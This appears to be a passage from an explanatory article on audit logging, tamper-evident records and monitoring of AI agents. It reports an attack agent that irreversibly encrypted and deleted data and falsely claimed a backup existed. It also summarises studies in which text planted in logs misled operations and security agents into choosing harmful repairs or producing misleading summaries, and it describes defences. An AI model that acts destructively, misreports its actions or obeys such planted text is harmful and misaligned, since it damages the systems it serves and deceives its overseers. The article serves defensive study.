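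The comparison is only about speed. JADEPUFFER's logins went to a database server's own services, which CloudTrail does not cover. Clark does not say what alerts the victim had or when they arrived.

The attack also lasted much longer than 31 seconds. The agent sent more than 600 pieces of code in total, and before it encrypted anything, it spent about eight minutes checking whether it could get from the database to the underlying machine. An alert five minutes after those checks began could still have come in time to prevent the damage if software or a person had acted on it immediately. Delayed logs can therefore help contain a long intrusion, though they cannot prevent its individual steps.

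Some of those steps were irreversible. The agent encrypted 1,342 configuration items, deleted the originals, and displayed the key once without saving it, so the victim could not recover the data even by paying. Help Net Security reports that Sysdig, which sells software for blocking such actions, uses the case to argue that companies must stop an action before it completes. This is right for deleting a database, but an alert within a few minutes would still have been valuable during the agent's long search for credentials.

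Sysdig's evidence comes mainly from code the agent sent through the Langflow server. The researchers had no access to the agent's instructions, so they infer from the speed and accuracy of its corrections that no person intervened. They also treat the agent's comments with caution. According to one comment, the data was "already backed up" to another server, but Sysdig found no evidence of a backup.

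### Protecting the records

JADEPUFFER copied data to local files, reviewed the copies and then deleted them. An attacker can delete logs on a compromised machine in the same way, so the harness and the kernel sensor should send theirs to another machine within seconds. The harness should be able to add entries to the receiving store but not change or delete existing ones. The agent's role should have no access to the store, and a different team should administer the store.

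Hashes can reveal changes to stored entries. In a hash chain, each entry's hash covers both its own content and the previous hash:

hash of entry *n* = H(content of entry *n*, hash of entry *n* − 1)

If someone changes entry 40 in a hash-chained log, its hash no longer matches the one used to compute entry 41's hash. But someone who controls the whole store could recalculate every later hash, or remove the last 20 entries and leave a valid shorter chain. To detect either, the company can sign the latest hash every few minutes and keep the signature outside the store. For CloudTrail files, AWS's *Working with CloudTrail log files* describes how to check that they have not changed since delivery.

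Shah and Kathrotia suggest replacing identifiers in the log with keyed hashes and keeping the full text in a restricted store. An ordinary hash does little to protect a value like `clerk-0417`, because anyone can hash all 10,000 four-digit clerk numbers and look for a match. A keyed hash prevents this as long as the key stays secret.

None of this helps with events that never reached the store. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends comparing the events a client sends with those the analysis system receives. If the harness numbers its events and reports 412 in an hour, but the SIEM has only 397, someone should look for the missing 15. The paper also recommends auditing changes to the monitoring rules. Shah and Kathrotia consider two problems unsolved: actions through channels that nobody logs, and an agent that produces so many events that the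 important ones are lost. A separate storage quota for each agent would at least stop one agent from crowding out the others' records.

According to AWS, CloudTrail retries a failed delivery for 30 days, so repairing a broken storage bucket within that time can prevent log loss. Delivered log files stay indefinitely by default, but customers can set their own deletion rules, according to AWS's *Amazon CloudTrail FAQs*.

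How long records are kept should depend on how late an intrusion may be discovered. In September 2026 an outside researcher was still finding activity by OpenAI's agents from May, so 90 days of history would not have been enough. A year is a reasonable minimum for identifiers, tool names and audit logs, which contain little private text. Full prompts can be deleted much sooner, except those from sessions under investigation.

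Agents with long-term memory need another exception. Suppose the invoice agent stores a supplier's new bank details in March and uses them in November. Shah and Kathrotia advise keeping the original session as long as the memory exists, because otherwise nobody can check where the details came from.

### When a log misleads its reader

An authentic log can still contain false statements, because outsiders write some of its text. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) points out that whoever uploads a file to cloud storage chooses its name, and that client software supplies the request parameters and a description of itself. The provider records this text as written, and a model reviewing the log may then treat it as an instruction. Writable decoys add to the problem because an attacker can leave text in them that a defender is certain to read.

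Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, in *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, tested this on operations agents, which read logs, metrics and traces to diagnose faults and then propose or carry out repairs. The simulated attacker had no special access and used an automated tool to send faulty requests to an application's public pages. The application recorded parts of these requests in its error logs. The recorded text gave a plausible but false cause for the errors and recommended a harmful repair, such as installing an older program version that has a known security flaw.

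The researchers used three test applications, two agent designs, two models and three harmful repairs. They ran each of the 36 combinations five times, for 180 trials, and counted an attack as successful if the agent chose the attacker's repair.

| Condition | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| All trials | 90% |
| GPT-4o | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 84% |
| Social network, the most vulnerable of the three applications | 97% |
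| Application that recorded only web addresses from outsiders | 82% |

The paper also counts 20 failed runs, which implies a rate of 89% rather than 90%. Another model judged whether each repair matched the attacker's. The researchers checked 20 of its verdicts and found no mistakes, but its error rate could still be as high as about 14%. Both tested models were well behind the leading ones by the 2026 conference, and the newer one resisted better, so the 90% rate should not be applied to current models.

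The researchers tested ten standard prompt injections in the setting where their own attack, the false diagnoses, worked best. The agent never chose the harmful repair, and in more than half of the runs it identified the text as malicious. The false diagnoses worked because they looked like the information the agent needed for its job. Agents also added correct details about the system to the false explanation, which would make it more convincing to a person asked to approve the repair.

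Pasquini and colleagues also built a defence, AIOpsShield:

1. Before the agent goes into service, a tool sends a unique marker through the application's public inputs.
2. It searches the logs, metrics and traces for the marker to find the fields that outsiders can fill.
3. A language model writes templates that identify these fields in future entries.
4. During operation, AIOpsShield replaces their contents with neutral labels such as `User#12`. The same value always gets the same label, and people can still read the original.

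The researchers repeated the attacks with this defence, and none succeeded. But the test favoured the defence, because the same tool searched for vulnerable fields and carried out the attacks. An attacker who found a field the tool had missed would get through. The researchers acknowledge this gap and recommend that people check the templates. They also note that the method may fail on logs without a regular structure and cannot protect other inputs, such as a malicious tool.

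Masking is harder in security work. An operations agent can usually diagnose a fault without reading what a user typed, but a reviewer of the lamp case needs to know where the price list was going. A fixed rule could check the address first and give the reviewer a label such as "outside address, first seen today". The hidden text in the invoice is also evidence, so the reviewer may have to read it in a clearly marked field.

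*Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) tested whether text placed in logs could attack models that help security teams. The tests covered 48 conditions with the small model GPT-4o mini. Direct commands to ignore instructions did not work when the model had to classify events. Summarization was the most vulnerable task, and some attacks still worked under each of the four defences. An analyst who reads only a model's summary could therefore miss the attack, so each statement in the summary should link to the original log entries.

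A model reviewer should also have limited power: it can raise the priority of an alert, but it should not be able to close an alert that a fixed rule has raised, change permissions or delete logs. It should also check claims of authority against records. If the lamp invoice contains the line "purchasing has approved this transfer", the reviewer should look for an entry in the approval system. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study in which one planted line defeated a simple check on the origin of data in most of the runs the check would otherwise have flagged. The check became reliable against this trick when it matched each tool result to a call that the harness had made.

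### Choices that depend on the deployment

The cases support different choices between the cloud provider's detection and independent sensors. The provider's services suit a small company whose agents all run on one cloud, because they need little setup and can cover machines whose kernel the customer cannot access. Independent sensors are worth the extra work when agents run on several clouds or on staff laptops, or when they often start scripts. These sensors also let a company compare two records of the same action. Sysdig's chief technology officer, quoted by Help Net Security, says that when an agent's report and its actions do not match, "you have a detection". Gaps in a trace can also cause a mismatch, so a mismatch is a reason to investigate but does not prove harm.

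Blocking is better when a single action can cause permanent harm and a clear rule can identify it, as with sending a price list to an unknown address. Observation suits actions that are easy to reverse or that can be understood only in the context of a whole session. Many companies will want both for the same agent. A new blocking rule can start in alert mode, as Sysdig's policies do.

The choice between logging full content and keeping minimal records depends largely on whether the original material will still exist after an incident. The lamp invoice is a file in the company's own storage. If the company keeps old versions, the trace needs to include only the file's name, version and hash, and an investigator can find the hidden text without a second copy in the log. Web pages and messages in outside services can change or vanish within hours, so the trace of an agent that reads them needs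 to include the text itself. A company that is not allowed to keep such text, for example because it contains patients' details, will sometimes know what an agent did but not why. It should give that agent fewer permissions and block more of its outgoing actions in advance.
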